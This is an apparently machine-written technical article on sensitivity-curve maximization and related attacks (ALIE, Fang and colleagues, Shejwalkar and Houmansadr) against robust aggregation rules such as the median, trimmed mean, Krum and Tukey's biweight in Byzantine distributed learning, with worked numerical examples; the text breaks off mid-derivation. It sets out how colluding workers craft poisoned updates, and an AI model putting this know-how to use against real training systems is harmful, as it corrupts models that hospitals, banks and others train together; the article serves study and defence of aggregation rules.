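# Sensitivity-curve attacks on robust aggregation in distributed learning

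## Robust aggregation in distributed training and the curve that measures it

In distributed learning, many machines, called workers, train one model together. Each worker uses its own data to compute an update, which is a vector of proposed changes to the model, and sends it out. An aggregation rule then combines the updates into one vector. The usual rule is the average, but a single faulty or hostile worker can move the average to any value. Robust aggregation rules, such as the median, limit this harm. A sensitivity-curve attack looks for the harm still possible under such a rule by using the sensitivity curve, a tool from classical robust statistics that plots how far an added outlier moves an estimate against the outlier's value. The attacker sends malicious updates with the value at which the curve peaks. Some researchers hold that this search yields a powerful attack on any rule.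 Others prefer to judge a rule by an error bound that no attack can exceed.

### One round of training

Most training works by gradient descent. The gradient is the direction in which the model's error rises fastest, so the system takes a small step the opposite way and repeats. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, describe the version with a central server. The server sends the current parameters x(t) to all n workers. Each honest worker draws a sample of its data, estimates the gradient and sends the estimate back. The server applies the aggregation rule F to the updates V₁, …, Vₙ and moves the parameters:

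x(t+1) = x(t) − γ(t) · F(V₁, …, Vₙ),

where γ(t) is the step size. If a worker stays silent, the server counts its update as zero. Federated learning follows the same pattern with workers that keep their raw data to themselves, for instance hospitals, banks or phones.

Decentralized learning has no server. *Sensitivity Curve Maximization* (Schroth, Vlaski and Zoubir, 2024) analyses a scheme in which each worker holds its own copy of the model. The worker takes a gradient step on that copy, sends the resulting weights to its neighbours in the network, and replaces its weights with an aggregate of its own and those it received. An update here is a full set of model weights. Every honest worker runs its own aggregation, so n counts the workers in one neighbourhood and f counts the Byzantine workers among them. A malicious worker can send a different vector to each neighbour. The scheme includes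 federated learning as the special case in which every worker is connected to every other.

Averaging fails in both settings, and the proof takes one line. Suppose an attacker controls worker n and wants the output to equal some vector U. It sends

Vₙ = nU − (V₁ + … + Vₙ₋₁),

and the average of all n updates is exactly U. Blanchard and colleagues prove the same for every weighted sum with non-zero weights. The server could give the attacker's update a weight of zero, but only if it knew which worker to exclude. Averaging a random subset of the updates does not help either, according to Chen, Su and Xu (2017), in *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*, because their attacker also knows the server's random draws.

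### The threat model

The word "Byzantine" comes from a 1982 paper in which Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease described generals who must agree on a plan even though some of them are traitors. The term covers accidents as well as malice, since a stalled process or a badly drawn data sample can also produce a wrong update.

The standard model is a worst case in which f of the n workers may send any vector they like. These workers know the aggregation rule, see every honest update before they choose their own, and can coordinate. An attacker with these powers is called omniscient. Chen and colleagues also let the attacker read all the data on all the machines and take over a different set of workers in each round. The server is still assumed to be reliable, and the attacker cannot alter what honest workers send. Chen and colleagues also assume that the server knows an upper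 limit on f, which it can estimate from past failures. This assumption is much easier to justify for faulty hardware than for an adversary, yet Krum needs the limit as an input, and anyone who sets up a trimmed mean has to guess it.

No aggregation rule can cope once the number of Byzantine workers, f, reaches half the total, n, because the attackers can then imitate an honest population and no one can tell from the updates which group is genuine. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) state this limit precisely in *Byzantine Machine Learning*. A rule's worst-case error, relative to the spread of the honest updates, can be finite only if n is greater than 2f.

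### Four robust rules

The coordinate-wise median treats a vector as a list of separate numbers. Writing xᵢₖ for the k-th coordinate of update i, the k-th coordinate of the output is

gₖ = median of x₁ₖ, …, xₙₖ.

*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) bases one of its two main training algorithms on the coordinate-wise median. The output need not equal any update that a worker sent, since each coordinate may come from a different worker. When n is even, statisticians usually average the two middle values, while *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Sparse Learning Revisited* (2026) takes the lower one.

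The second algorithm of Yin and colleagues uses the coordinate-wise trimmed mean. In each coordinate the server sorts the n values, deletes the b smallest and the b largest, and averages the rest:

gₖ = (sum of the remaining values in coordinate k) / (n − 2b).

The coordinate-wise trimmed mean deletes the b largest and b smallest of the n values in each coordinate and averages the rest. With b = 0 it is the plain average, and as b approaches n/2 it becomes the median. *ByzFL* (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025), which presents a software library for testing such rules, includes a small example. Three honest workers send (1, 2, 3), (4, 5, 6) and (7, 8, 9), and one attacker sends the honest average with its sign reversed, (−4, −5, −6). With b = 1, the first coordinates are −4, 1, 4 and 7, so the rule deletes −4 and 7 and averages 1 and 4 to get 2.5. The full output is (2.5, 3.5, 4.5),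 while the honest average is (4, 5, 6). The rule removes the malicious value in every coordinate, but the result is still 1.5 too low because it also removes the largest honest value.

Krum, the rule of Blanchard and colleagues, picks out one whole update. It gives each update i a score,

s(i) = sum of ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² over the n − f − 2 updates xⱼ closest to xᵢ,

and outputs the update with the lowest score. The restriction to close neighbours matters. Suppose the server instead chose the update with the smallest summed squared distance to all the others. Then f − 1 attackers could send vectors from some remote region and drag the centre of the whole cloud towards them, and the last attacker could send that centre. The centre minimizes the sum of squared distances, so the server would be certain to choose it. By ignoring the farthest updates, Krum blocks this trick, provided that 2f + 2 is less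 than n.

MultiKrum averages the m updates with the lowest scores, so Krum is the case m = 1. According to Bareilles and colleagues, practitioners clearly prefer MultiKrum because it discards fewer honest updates. Blanchard and colleagues first proposed running Krum repeatedly, removing the selected update each time, until m updates had been chosen; the current definition computes the scores once. The number of neighbours used in the score also varies between papers. Bareilles and colleagues count the n − f nearest points including xᵢ itself, which is one real neighbour more than the original. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) makes the same change to raise the number of attackers the rule can tolerate from f < (n − 2)/2 to f < n/2. For n = 11 and f = 2, the original score uses seven neighbours and the later one uses eight. Schroth and colleagues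 keep the original count.

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates:

g = the y that minimizes ‖y − x₁‖ + … + ‖y − xₙ‖.

The geometric median is the point g that minimizes the sum of distances to the workers' updates. In one dimension it is the ordinary median. Minimizing the sum of squared distances would instead give the average, as Chen and colleagues point out. Unless g falls on one of the updates, the unit vectors pointing from g to each update sum to zero. Every update therefore has a pull of the same size on g, and an attacker gains no extra influence by moving its update farther away, though it can still choose the direction. Chen and colleagues first average the updates in batches, then take the geometric median of the batch averages.

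### Tukey's sensitivity curve

The statistician John Tukey proposed the sensitivity curve around 1970. Huber (2002), in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*, describes it as a variant of the jackknife, an older device that recomputes an estimate with one observation left out. Tukey added an imaginary observation z to n − 1 real ones:

SC(z) = n · (T(x₁, …, xₙ₋₁, z) − T(x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)),

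where T is the estimate. The curve appeared in the mimeographed draft of his *Exploratory Data Analysis* but not in the book that came out in 1977, and Huber counts it among the ideas that spread through folklore more than through print. It suited Tukey's taste for the actual batch of data at hand over a hypothetical population behind it.

The factor n cancels the weight 1/n that each observation has in an average, so for the mean, SC(z) is z minus the mean of the other observations, whatever the sample size. Rousseeuw (2019), in *Robust Statistics, Part 1*, gives the logarithms of ten people's annual incomes. Nine lie between 9.52 and 10.47, and the tenth is 15.21. Adding the tenth moves the mean from 9.97 to 10.49 and the median from 9.96 to 9.98. At z = 15.21, SC(z) is therefore about 5.2 for the mean and about 0.15 for the median.

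One outlier is too few to describe f colluding workers. Schroth, Vlaski and Zoubir (2023), in *Attacks on Robust Distributed Learning Schemes via Sensitivity Curve Maximization*, extended the definition to f identical outliers. Let H be the set of n − f honest updates, and let agg be the aggregation rule. Then

SC(z) = n · (agg(H together with f copies of z) − agg(H)).

When updates have d coordinates, SC(z) is also a vector, and its length is the height of the curve at z. Dividing that height by n gives the distance between the rule's output and what it would have returned on the honest updates alone.

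Because of the choice of reference, the curve leaves out the error of rules that miss the honest average even with no attacker present. Schroth and colleagues make the outliers identical to keep the search manageable, but attackers who can send f different vectors have many more options, in addition to sending identical ones. The peak of the curve is therefore a lower limit on the damage that f workers can do in one round. The curve also depends on H, so the same rule has a somewhat different curve in every round as the honest updates change.

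### Reading the curve

Tukey's biweight, a robust estimate that gives distant values less and less weight and finally none, makes a good sketch. In a large sample its curve is, up to a constant factor,

ψ(z) = z · (1 − z²/c²)² for |z| ≤ c, and 0 beyond,

with z measured from the centre of the data. A common setting is c = 4.685. Starting from zero at the centre, the curve rises almost in a straight line, reaches a height of 1.34 at z = 2.10, sinks again, and touches zero at z = 4.685. The left half is the same shape turned upside down.

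The curve's greatest height, here 1.34, is the gross-error sensitivity, the worst effect an outlier can have. Extreme values have no effect on this estimate, and the worst outlier lies at a moderate distance, among values that honest data could easily produce.

The rejection point is the distance beyond which the curve stays at zero, here 4.685. *On a Fast, Robust Estimator of the Mode* defines the finite-sample version as the smallest distance at which adding the outlier no longer changes the estimate. Many robust rules, including the median, have no rejection point. The median counts a far outlier as one more value on its side, so the outlier continues to affect the estimate however distant it is.

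Local-shift sensitivity is the steepest slope between any two points of the curve, the largest value of |SC(z₁) − SC(z₂)| / |z₁ − z₂|. In the sketch it equals 1, at the centre. It measures how strongly the estimate reacts when an observation moves slightly, for example through rounding. Frank Hampel introduced it in 1974, and statisticians have used it far less than the other measures. Where the curve is steep, an attacker who slightly misplaces the outlier loses much of the effect.

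### Influence function, breakdown point and maximum bias

Hampel's influence function replaces the sample with a probability distribution F and the added outlier with a vanishing amount of contamination. If Δₓ puts all its probability on the point x, then

IF(x) = limit, as ε goes to 0, of (T((1 − ε)F + εΔₓ) − T(F)) / ε.

*The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (Hampel, 1974) calls the influence function "essentially the first derivative of an estimator". Setting ε = 1/n and using the sample itself as F, without taking the limit, gives Tukey's curve for one outlier. For standard normal data, the mean's influence function is x. The median's is 1.25 for every positive x and −1.25 for every negative x, so its gross-error sensitivity is finite, but the jump at zero makes its local-shift sensitivity infinite. Because the influence function depends on an estimator and a distribution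 rather than a particular set of honest updates, it is easier to work with but less useful to someone attacking a particular round.

A derivative describes the effect of small changes, but attackers may control a large share of the updates. The breakdown point is the smallest contamination rate f/n at which an attacker can move the output arbitrarily far. One worker is enough to do this to the mean, so its breakdown point is 1/n, which tends to 0 as n grows. The trimmed mean has a breakdown point of (b + 1)/n. The coordinate-wise median and the geometric median both reach about one half, which is the highest possible for any rule whose output shifts along with its data.

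Neither of these quantities determines the other. Rousseeuw notes that a suitably tuned Huber estimate, which limits the pull of distant values, has the same influence function as a trimmed mean that drops the lowest and highest 25% of values. Yet the trimmed mean breaks down at 25% contamination and the Huber estimate at 50%.

Between the two extremes lies the maximum-bias curve. For each contamination rate ε it gives the largest shift that any contaminating distribution G can cause:

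maxbias(ε) = the largest |T((1 − ε)F + εG) − T(F)| over all G.

The slope of this curve at ε = 0 is the gross-error sensitivity, and the curve rises to infinity at the breakdown point. For the median and standard normal data, Rousseeuw gives the formula Φ⁻¹(1/(2 − 2ε)), where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching value on the normal curve. At ε = 2/11 the formula gives 0.28, while linear extrapolation from the influence function gives 0.23. At ε = 0.4 the values are 0.97 and 0.50. The linear extrapolation is therefore fairly accurate for a few attackers but poor for a large minority.

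Maximum bias is the classical measure closest to what a defender cares about, because it allows every arrangement of outliers. The sensitivity curve for f identical outliers considers the same contamination rate but a narrower set of arrangements, and it uses a finite sample that an omniscient attacker can see.

### What robustness costs

No attacker can influence a server that always outputs zero, as Yin and colleagues remark, but such a server learns nothing. Useful rules give up some efficiency for robustness, where efficiency means how precisely a rule estimates when all the data are clean. For Gaussian (normal) data, the median's efficiency relative to the mean is 2/π, about 0.64, so a median of 157 honest values is roughly as precise as a mean of 100.

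The loss of efficiency slows training. When Schroth and colleagues (2023) simulated a network of 32 workers without attackers, the average converged fastest and the median slowest. For a fair comparison, they tuned the other rules to an efficiency of 0.95. The trimmed mean could then discard only 6.88% of the values at each end, so it breaks down once attackers hold more than about 7% of the updates. At the same efficiency, the biweight keeps a breakdown point close to one half. The biweight seems much better by this measure, but the breakdown point only marks the share of attackers at which the damage becomes unlimited. It doesn't measure how much damage a patient attacker can do below that share.

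Huber, who helped found robust statistics, thought that statisticians had come to overrate high breakdown points. He wrote that uncritically insisting on a breakdown point of nearly 50% is just as foolish as unthinkingly using a procedure whose breakdown point is below 5%.

### A sample of eleven values

The curves are easy to compute by hand in a small example. Nine honest workers send the integers from −4 to 4, one each, and two Byzantine workers both send z. So n = 11, f = 2 and d = 1, and the contamination rate is 2/11, about 18%. The honest mean and median are both 0, and the honest variance, the average squared distance from the honest mean, is 60/9, about 6.7. Both 9 and 11 are odd, so all the usual conventions for the median agree.

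Under plain averaging the honest values cancel and the output is 2z/11. The sensitivity curve is

SC(z) = 11 · (2z/11 − 0) = 2z,

a straight line through the origin. At z = 4, where the two attackers send the same number as the highest honest worker, the output is already 0.73. At z = 550 it is 100. The line has no peak and never returns to zero, which means that both the gross-error sensitivity and the rejection point are infinite. With two attackers among eleven, the robust rules put a ceiling on the curve, and the attack built on it begins by finding where the curve is highest.

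## The case for attacking an aggregator at the peak of its sensitivity curve

In 2023, Schroth and colleagues proposed the attack at the curve's peak, which they called sensitivity curve maximization (SCM), and they extended it in a December 2024 preprint. One of SCM's first targets was Tukey's biweight, a robust aggregation rule that Vlaski, Schroth and colleagues had recommended in *Robust and Efficient Aggregation for Distributed Learning* (2022). Schroth defended a doctoral thesis, *Robust Methods for Distributed Learning*, in March 2025 (TU Darmstadt, *PhD defense by Christian Schroth*, 2025).

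### One definition for every rule

Sending random noise or reversing the sign of an update requires almost no knowledge, but most robust rules withstand such attacks. An attack designed around one rule's weakness can do great damage to that rule but fail against others. There are also general-purpose heuristics, which Schroth and colleagues say "seem to work well, but might not be optimal". They wanted a method that could find the most damaging outlier for any rule, without the need to invent a new attack for each new defence.

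Their definition of an optimal attack mentions no particular rule. Let H again be the set of honest updates and Z a set of f malicious ones. The optimal attack is

Z* = the Z that maximizes dist(agg(H together with Z), agg(H)),

where dist is some measure of distance. The main theorem concerns squared Euclidean distance and a Z that consists of f copies of one vector z. In that case the optimal attack is the z at which the sensitivity curve is highest. The proof is one line:

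‖agg(H together with f copies of z) − agg(H)‖² = ‖SC(z)‖² / n².

Since n is fixed, the same z maximizes both sides. The theorem therefore restates the definition of the curve, and the harder task is to compute the curve for a given rule and find its peak.

An attacker who can run the rule can always find the peak by trial and error, at least in one dimension, by trying many values of z, recording each output, and keeping the best. The same method works in any dimension for coordinate-wise rules, because the squared height of the curve is the sum of the squares of its d coordinates, and the k-th of these depends only on the k-th coordinate of z. The attacker can therefore run d separate one-dimensional searches. Krum and the geometric median do not split up in this way, and for them a grid with 100 values per coordinate would have 100 to the power d points.

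### What the theorem leaves out

For some rules, restricting the attacker to identical outliers does not weaken the attack. With the median or the trimmed mean, raising one input never lowers the output, so in each coordinate f copies of a sufficiently extreme value do as much harm as any f different values. This argument does not apply to rules that compare whole vectors.

Squaring the distance leaves the peak in the same place. But the choice of Euclidean distance matters when d is greater than 1, because this distance ignores direction. Moving the output one unit along the direction of descent may speed up training, while moving it one unit the other way slows training down, yet both count as equally harmful. Schroth and colleagues leave other distances to future work. The theorem also covers only a single round, and the preprint adds a separate condition to keep successive attacks pointing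 the same way.

The choice of reference point can change which attack is strongest. SCM measures displacement from the rule's own output on the honest updates, whereas a defender usually wants to know the distance from the honest average. Suppose five honest workers send 0, 0, 1, 5 and 9, two attackers join them, and the server takes the median. The honest median is 1 and the honest average is 3. If both attackers send very large values, the median moves to 5. If they send very negative values, it moves to 0. SCM chooses the large values because they move the median by 4 instead of 1. But they leave the median's distance from the honest average at 2, whereas the negative values would increase it to 3.

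### Choosing among equal peaks

Many curves have no single highest point. Beyond a certain distance, the median's curve is flat, so an outlier of ten million does no more than an outlier of ten. In 2023 Schroth and colleagues broke such ties by taking the smallest value that reaches the maximum:

z_opt = the z with the smallest |z| among all z that maximize SC(z).

Both values would have the same effect on the rule, but a server that also checks updates for implausible size would catch the larger one. The preference for small values comes from "A Little Is Enough", an attack described below.

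Read literally, the formula measures size from zero, which makes sense only if the honest values lie around zero. If they centre on −50 and the curve's peak is flat from −49 upwards, the formula picks 0, which is 50 units from the centre, although −49 would work equally well. The explicit recipes in the same paper avoid this problem by measuring from the median of the data. The 2024 theorem has no tie-break, so the attacker can choose among the peaks on other grounds.

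### M-estimators: a peak with a formula

For one large family of rules the attacker needs no trial and error. An M-estimator returns the value μ that solves

ψ((x₁ − μ)/σ) + … + ψ((xₙ − μ)/σ) = 0,

where σ is an estimate of the spread of the data and the function ψ sets how hard a value at a given distance pulls on the output. With ψ(u) = u the solution is the average. The Talwar rule uses ψ(u) = u for |u| ≤ c and 0 beyond, so it averages all the values within c spreads of μ and drops the rest. Tukey's biweight uses the gradually fading ψ given earlier, u · (1 − u²/c²)² for |u| ≤ c.

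If f attackers send z, they add f · ψ((z − μ)/σ) to the sum. The larger this term, the farther μ must move to bring the sum back to zero. The attackers therefore want to be at the distance where ψ is highest. For the biweight, the derivative is

ψ′(u) = (1 − u²/c²) · (1 − 5u²/c²),

which is zero at u = c/√5 and at u = c. The first is the peak, at 2.10 for the usual c, and the second is the rejection point. Talwar's ψ is a straight line that drops suddenly to zero, so its peak is at the edge, u = c. Schroth and colleagues set c = 2.7955 for Talwar to give it the same efficiency of 0.95 as the biweight.

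The December 2024 preprint by Schroth and colleagues adds two rules to the list. Huber's ψ rises until c and then stays level, so c is the smallest value that maximizes it. For the M-estimator derived from Student's t distribution with ν degrees of freedom, ψ peaks at √ν.

These peaks are distances in units of spread from the centre of the data. To obtain a number to send, the attacker has to undo the rule's own standardization. The usual centre is the median and the usual spread is the median absolute deviation (MAD), the median of the values' distances from their median. Statisticians multiply the MAD by 1.4826 so that it matches the standard deviation when the data are normal. Writing c₀ for the peak of ψ, the first attempt is

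z₁ = c₀ · MAD(H) + median(H).

This attempt is off target because the server computes the median and the MAD from all n updates, including the malicious ones, which change both. The attacker therefore adds f copies of z₁ to the honest values and repeats the calculation:

z₂ = c₀ · MAD(H together with f copies of z₁) + median(H together with f copies of z₁).

A third pass changes little or nothing, because the median depends mainly on how many values lie on each side of it and hardly at all on how far away they are.

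The second pass strengthens the attack on the sample of eleven values from the previous section. The nine honest integers from −4 to 4 have median 0 and MAD 2, or 2.97 after the correction factor. For the biweight, z₁ is 2.10 × 2.97, about 6.21. Two copies of 6.21 move the median to 1 and raise the MAD to 3, or 4.45 after correction, so z₂ is about 10.32. Sending 6.21 moves the biweight's output from 0 to 1.11, and sending 10.32 moves it to 1.47. If the malicious values exceed about 22, the biweight drops both and its output returns to 0.

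The formula is slightly inexact because ψ measures distance from the attacked output rather than from the median. The true peak in this example is near 10.8, but moving there would gain the attackers less than 0.01. The worst outlier is surprisingly large, at more than twice the largest honest value. The attackers' own values widen the spread that the rule uses to define the normal range, so it accepts more extreme values.

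For Talwar, the two passes give attack values of 8.29 and 13.43, with outputs of 1.51 and 2.44. At 13.43 the rule keeps all eleven values, so it does no better than a plain average. If the attackers send 13.5 instead, the rule drops both of their values in the first step, because it starts from the median, and returns 0. An attacker who knows the honest values only roughly would do better to stay well below the point where the rule starts dropping values.

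The biweight's curve has equal peaks above and below the centre, so with d coordinates there are 2^d equally good malicious vectors. The preprint advises using the same one in every round. Other rules have no exact formula for the peak. Iterative Outlier Scissor, for example, repeatedly removes the update farthest from the average until f are gone. Schroth and colleagues approximate its peak by placing the malicious updates at the distance of the last update removed, in a direction of their choice.

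### Older attacks as points on a curve

The theory also helps explain why older attacks work. The average's sensitivity curve has no peak, so the most damaging value is the largest one attackers can send. The crude attack of sending enormous numbers is therefore SCM applied to the average.

"A Little Is Enough", or ALIE, takes the opposite approach. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, asked how far malicious workers can stray from the honest average while still looking ordinary. Their attack aims to capture the median. Together with the f attackers, s honest workers on the same side would make a majority, where

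s = ⌊n/2 + 1⌋ − f,

and the half-brackets mean rounding down. The attackers therefore look for a value that about s honest workers exceed. If the honest values in a coordinate follow a normal distribution, this value lies z_max standard deviations from their mean, with

z_max = Φ⁻¹((n − f − s) / (n − f)).

Each attacker then sends either μₖ + z_max · σₖ or μₖ − z_max · σₖ in coordinate k, where μₖ and σₖ are the mean and standard deviation of the honest updates. For n = 100 and f = 10, s is 41 and the fraction is 49/90, or 0.544, which gives a z_max of only 0.11. About 41 honest workers lie beyond the ten attackers, which puts 51 of the 100 workers at or beyond the attackers' value, so the median falls on that value.

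Schroth and colleagues give the formula in this form. The February 2019 preprint by Baruch and colleagues uses the fraction (n − s)/n, which gives 0.23 in the same example. Only about 37 of the 90 honest workers would be expected to lie beyond 0.23, four too few for a majority. Dividing by the number of honest workers makes more sense, since only their updates follow the normal distribution.

ALIE never computes a sensitivity curve. Schroth and colleagues interpret its normal distribution as a substitute for one, which leads the attacker to a value where the true curve is fairly high. The substitute works well against the median. The maximum-bias formula in the previous section gives 0.14 as the largest possible shift at a contamination rate of 10%, and ALIE's 0.11 achieves about four fifths of that. It is a poor substitute against the biweight, whose ψ is only 0.11 at 0.11 standard deviations,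 compared with 1.34 at the peak. The shift is roughly proportional to ψ when the share of attackers is small, so SCM would do about twelve times as much damage in one round.

The curve also explains an odd result in the ALIE paper. When Baruch and colleagues used their attack during training, plain averaging lost less accuracy than any of the robust rules they tried. The average's curve is low near the centre. In one set-up, 12 of 51 workers sent values 1.5 standard deviations from the mean, which moves the average by only about 0.35 standard deviations, whereas Krum can select a malicious update and adopt the full 1.5.

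MixTailor draws an aggregation rule at random from a fixed set in every round, so an attacker cannot tailor an outlier to the rule in advance. Schroth and colleagues point out that its sensitivity curve is the average of its members' curves, and conclude that MixTailor is only as good as its worst member. This is right if the set includes plain averaging, whose curve rises without limit and makes the average curve do the same. If every member has a bounded curve, however, the peak of the average cannot exceed that of the worst member and will often be lower, since a single outlier can seldom reach the peaks of several curves at once.

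### Searching along a line

Other researchers had already treated the choice of a malicious update as an optimization problem. Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, maximize

sᵀ(w − w′),

where w is the output if the compromised workers behave honestly, w′ is the attacked output, and s contains a +1 or −1 for each coordinate according to whether it would have risen or fallen. The sum adds up how far the attack pushes each coordinate the wrong way. Unlike the height of the sensitivity curve, it therefore takes direction into account. Fang and colleagues had also tried maximizing deviation in any direction, which is close to SCM's objective. In training this worked well against Krum but much less well against the median and the trimmed mean.

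Against Krum, Fang and colleagues' attacker starts from the model that the server sent out and moves against s by a distance set by λ. The attacker computes an upper limit for λ, tests whether Krum would select the resulting update, and halves λ until it does. The other malicious workers send nearly identical updates, because Krum favours an update with close neighbours. The attacker needs no search against the median or the trimmed mean, because Fang and colleagues show that any values beyond the honest extreme on the harmful side maximize their objective.

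Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021), in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, set out a more general attack. All malicious workers send

honest average + γ · p,

where p is a direction and γ a scale, and the attacker maximizes the distance between the honest average and the rule's output. Optimizing both p and γ is difficult because most robust rules are not differentiable, so they fix p and search only for γ. They try three directions: the negative of the honest average, the negative of its signs, and the negative of the standard deviation in each coordinate. The choice makes a great difference. With the first of these, their attack on Krum raised accuracy on the MNIST handwritten digits but reduced it to random guessing on another dataset, Purchase.

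Shejwalkar and Houmansadr also use a finer search for the scale. Suppose Krum would select the malicious update at any scale up to 9 and the search starts at 10. Halving stops at 5, the first scale it tries that works. Their search raises the scale after a success and lowers it after a failure, in ever smaller steps, so it approaches 9.

The ByzFL library offers two attacks of the same kind, Opt-ALIE and Opt-IPM. González and colleagues adapt them from ALIE and inner product manipulation (IPM), which sends a negative multiple of the honest average. Instead of using a fixed scale, each searches a grid for the scale that moves the aggregator's output farthest from the honest average.

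| Attack | What the attacker fixes | What the attacker searches for | Reference for displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALIE | direction and scale | nothing | none |
| Fang and colleagues, against Krum | direction, from the signs | scale, by halving | output if all workers behave |
| Shejwalkar and Houmansadr | one of three directions | scale, in shrinking steps | honest average |
| Opt-ALIE and Opt-IPM | direction of the original attack | scale, on a grid | honest average |
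| SCM | identical copies | the whole vector | rule's output on honest updates |

Schroth and colleagues wrote in 2024 that, to their knowledge, no existing method could design a powerful attack on an arbitrary robust rule. This seems inconsistent with the work of Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, whose objective applies to any rule and differs from SCM's mainly in its reference point. The preprint cites their paper, but its simulations compare SCM only with simpler attacks such as large values and ALIE. SCM is more distinctive in using the curve's shape to locate the worst outlier, sometimes by a formula, without first choosing a direction.

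How much this freedom helps the attacker depends on the rule. Against a coordinate-wise biweight, SCM sends the median plus a fixed multiple of the MAD in every coordinate, while Opt-ALIE sends the mean plus a fixed multiple of the standard deviation. If the honest updates are roughly normal, these vectors lie on almost the same line, and a wide enough grid search would find a value near SCM's even if the attacker didn't know ψ. SCM gains an advantage when the honest values have different distributions in different coordinates, because it can then choose a separate scale for each.

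## Where the worst outliers lie for the median and the trimmed mean

An attacker can find the worst outlier for the biweight from its function ψ. The median and the trimmed mean sort values instead of weighting them, so the attacker finds their worst outliers by counting places in the sorted list. This can be done by hand for a sample of eleven values, in which nine honest workers send the integers from −4 to 4 and two attackers both send z. The honest values are symmetric about zero, so it is enough to consider positive z.

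### The median's plateau

The median of eleven values is the sixth smallest. If z lies between 0 and 1, the five honest values from −4 to 0 are below it, the attackers occupy the sixth and seventh places, and the output is z. Once z passes 1, the sixth place belongs to the honest worker who sent 1, and it stays there however far z moves:

output = z for 0 ≤ z ≤ 1, and 1 for z ≥ 1.

The sensitivity curve is eleven times the shift in the median. It rises to 11 at z = 1 and stays there, so every z from 1 upward attains the maximum. Under the 2023 tie-break, the attackers send 1, the next honest value above the median. Near the centre, the median is much more sensitive than the average. At z = 1 the median has moved by 1 and the average by only 0.18, and the average does not move as far as the median until z = 5.5.

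Schroth and colleagues note a jump in the median's curve at the centre. With eleven values the jump is a steep ramp, with a slope of 11 where the average has a slope of 2. More workers make the ramp steeper and narrower. Take 999 honest values from a standard normal distribution and two attackers. The slope is then 1,001, but a typical gap between neighbouring values near the centre is only 0.0025, so the ramp ends at a height of about 2.5. In the limit it has no width at all. *Robust location estimation with missing data* (2010) gives the median's influence function as

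IF(y) = sign(y − μ) / (2p(μ)),

where p(μ) is the density of the data at the median μ. Its size for standard normal data is 1.25, so two attackers together make 2.5.

The density appears in the formula because it determines the gaps between neighbouring honest values. Adding f extra values above the median moves it up f/2 places in the sorted list of honest values, so the distance it moves depends on those gaps. If the four honest workers above the centre had sent 3, 3, 4 and 4, the same two attackers could have moved the median to 3.

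*Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026) finds that when honest updates have length at most C, replacing one client can move the coordinate-wise median by as much as 2C, the full width of the permitted range. Suppose six of eleven workers send C and five send −C. If one of the six switches to −C, the median moves from C to −C, while the average moves by only 2C/11. The median can therefore be a poor choice when honest workers split into two groups, even though its breakdown point is one half.

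Attacks have a much smaller effect when the data are Gaussian. Iverson, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Statistical Estimators with Bounded Empirical Sensitivity*, study the largest shift an attacker can cause by replacing k of n values. For odd n, they show that the median cannot move past the value k places above or below it. With Gaussian data, one attacker replacing a single value in one round can shift the median by an amount of order 1/n, far less than its ordinary sampling error, which is of order 1/√n. For n = 1,001, the shift is roughly 0.0025 and the sampling error roughly 0.04.

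Replacing values does more harm than adding them, because each replacement removes a value from one side of the sample and adds one to the other. Replacing two of the eleven integers from −5 to 5 can move the median two places, from 0 to 2, while adding two values to nine consecutive integers can move it only one. The sensitivity curve describes additions, which suits an attacker who controls a fixed set of workers. Chen and colleagues consider an attacker who can take over different workers in each round. That attacker could pick the workers with the lowest honest values, so the replacement bound applies.

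### How discarded outliers do harm

Now let the server use a trimmed mean that deletes two values at each end and averages the remaining seven. While z is below 3, the rule deletes −4, −3, 3 and 4 and keeps both malicious values. Between 3 and 4 it keeps one of them. From 4 upwards it deletes both:

output = 2z/7 for 0 ≤ z ≤ 3, (3 + z)/7 for 3 ≤ z ≤ 4, and 1 for z ≥ 4.

At the peak, the server discards every malicious value. As in the ByzFL example, the harm comes from the honest values that the rule deletes at the other end, here −4 and −3. The rule deletes the malicious values instead of 3 and 4, so the seven remaining values are the integers from −2 to 4, and their average is 1.

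This shape matches the prediction of classical theory. In *Semiparametric Estimation of Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments* (2021), the influence function of a trimmed mean rises in a straight line up to the trimming point and is constant beyond it. Because it does not return to zero, the trimmed mean has no rejection point, even though the word "trimming" suggests that distant values drop out of the calculation.

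Schroth and colleagues (2023) describe an attack that does not reach this peak. They place the malicious values just inside the cut, so that the rule keeps all of them, and say this has "a maximal influence on the aggregated weight". In the example, their attack sends 3, which produces 6/7, or about 0.86. Sending 4 or more produces 1, even though the rule then deletes both values.

The guarantee behind the plateau needs at least as many deletions per side as there are attackers. If f is at most b, no surviving value can exceed every honest one, because it and the b values deleted above it would make b + 1 malicious values. With only one deletion per side, the server deletes one attacker's value and keeps the other's. For z ≥ 4 the survivors are the integers from −3 to 4 and one z, so

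output = (4 + z)/9.

At z = 4 this is 0.89, slightly less than the 1 that attackers can reach when the rule deletes two values per side. At z = 100 it is 11.6, and it grows without limit. Schroth and colleagues plot the same change in their 2024 preprint. The curve levels off when there are fewer outliers than deletions per side and becomes a rising line when there are more.

Setting b equal to the number of attackers is common. *Effective and secure federated online learning to rank* (2024) does so and cites earlier work on federated learning for the practice. Underestimating the number of attackers by one makes the error unbounded.

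### Many Gaussian values

Both rules have a maximum displacement of 1 in the integer sample because its values are evenly spaced. When the attackers' values are far above all the others and b equals f, the median rule gives the median of the honest values left after removing the f lowest, and the trimmed mean gives their average. These are equal for evenly spaced numbers, but for normal data, cutting off the lower tail leaves a distribution with a long upper tail, which pulls the average above the median.

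Suppose the honest values are numerous and follow a standard normal distribution, and attackers send 10% of all updates. If the attackers are far to the right, the median m is the point with half of all values below it. All of these are honest, so

0.9 · Φ(m) = 0.5,

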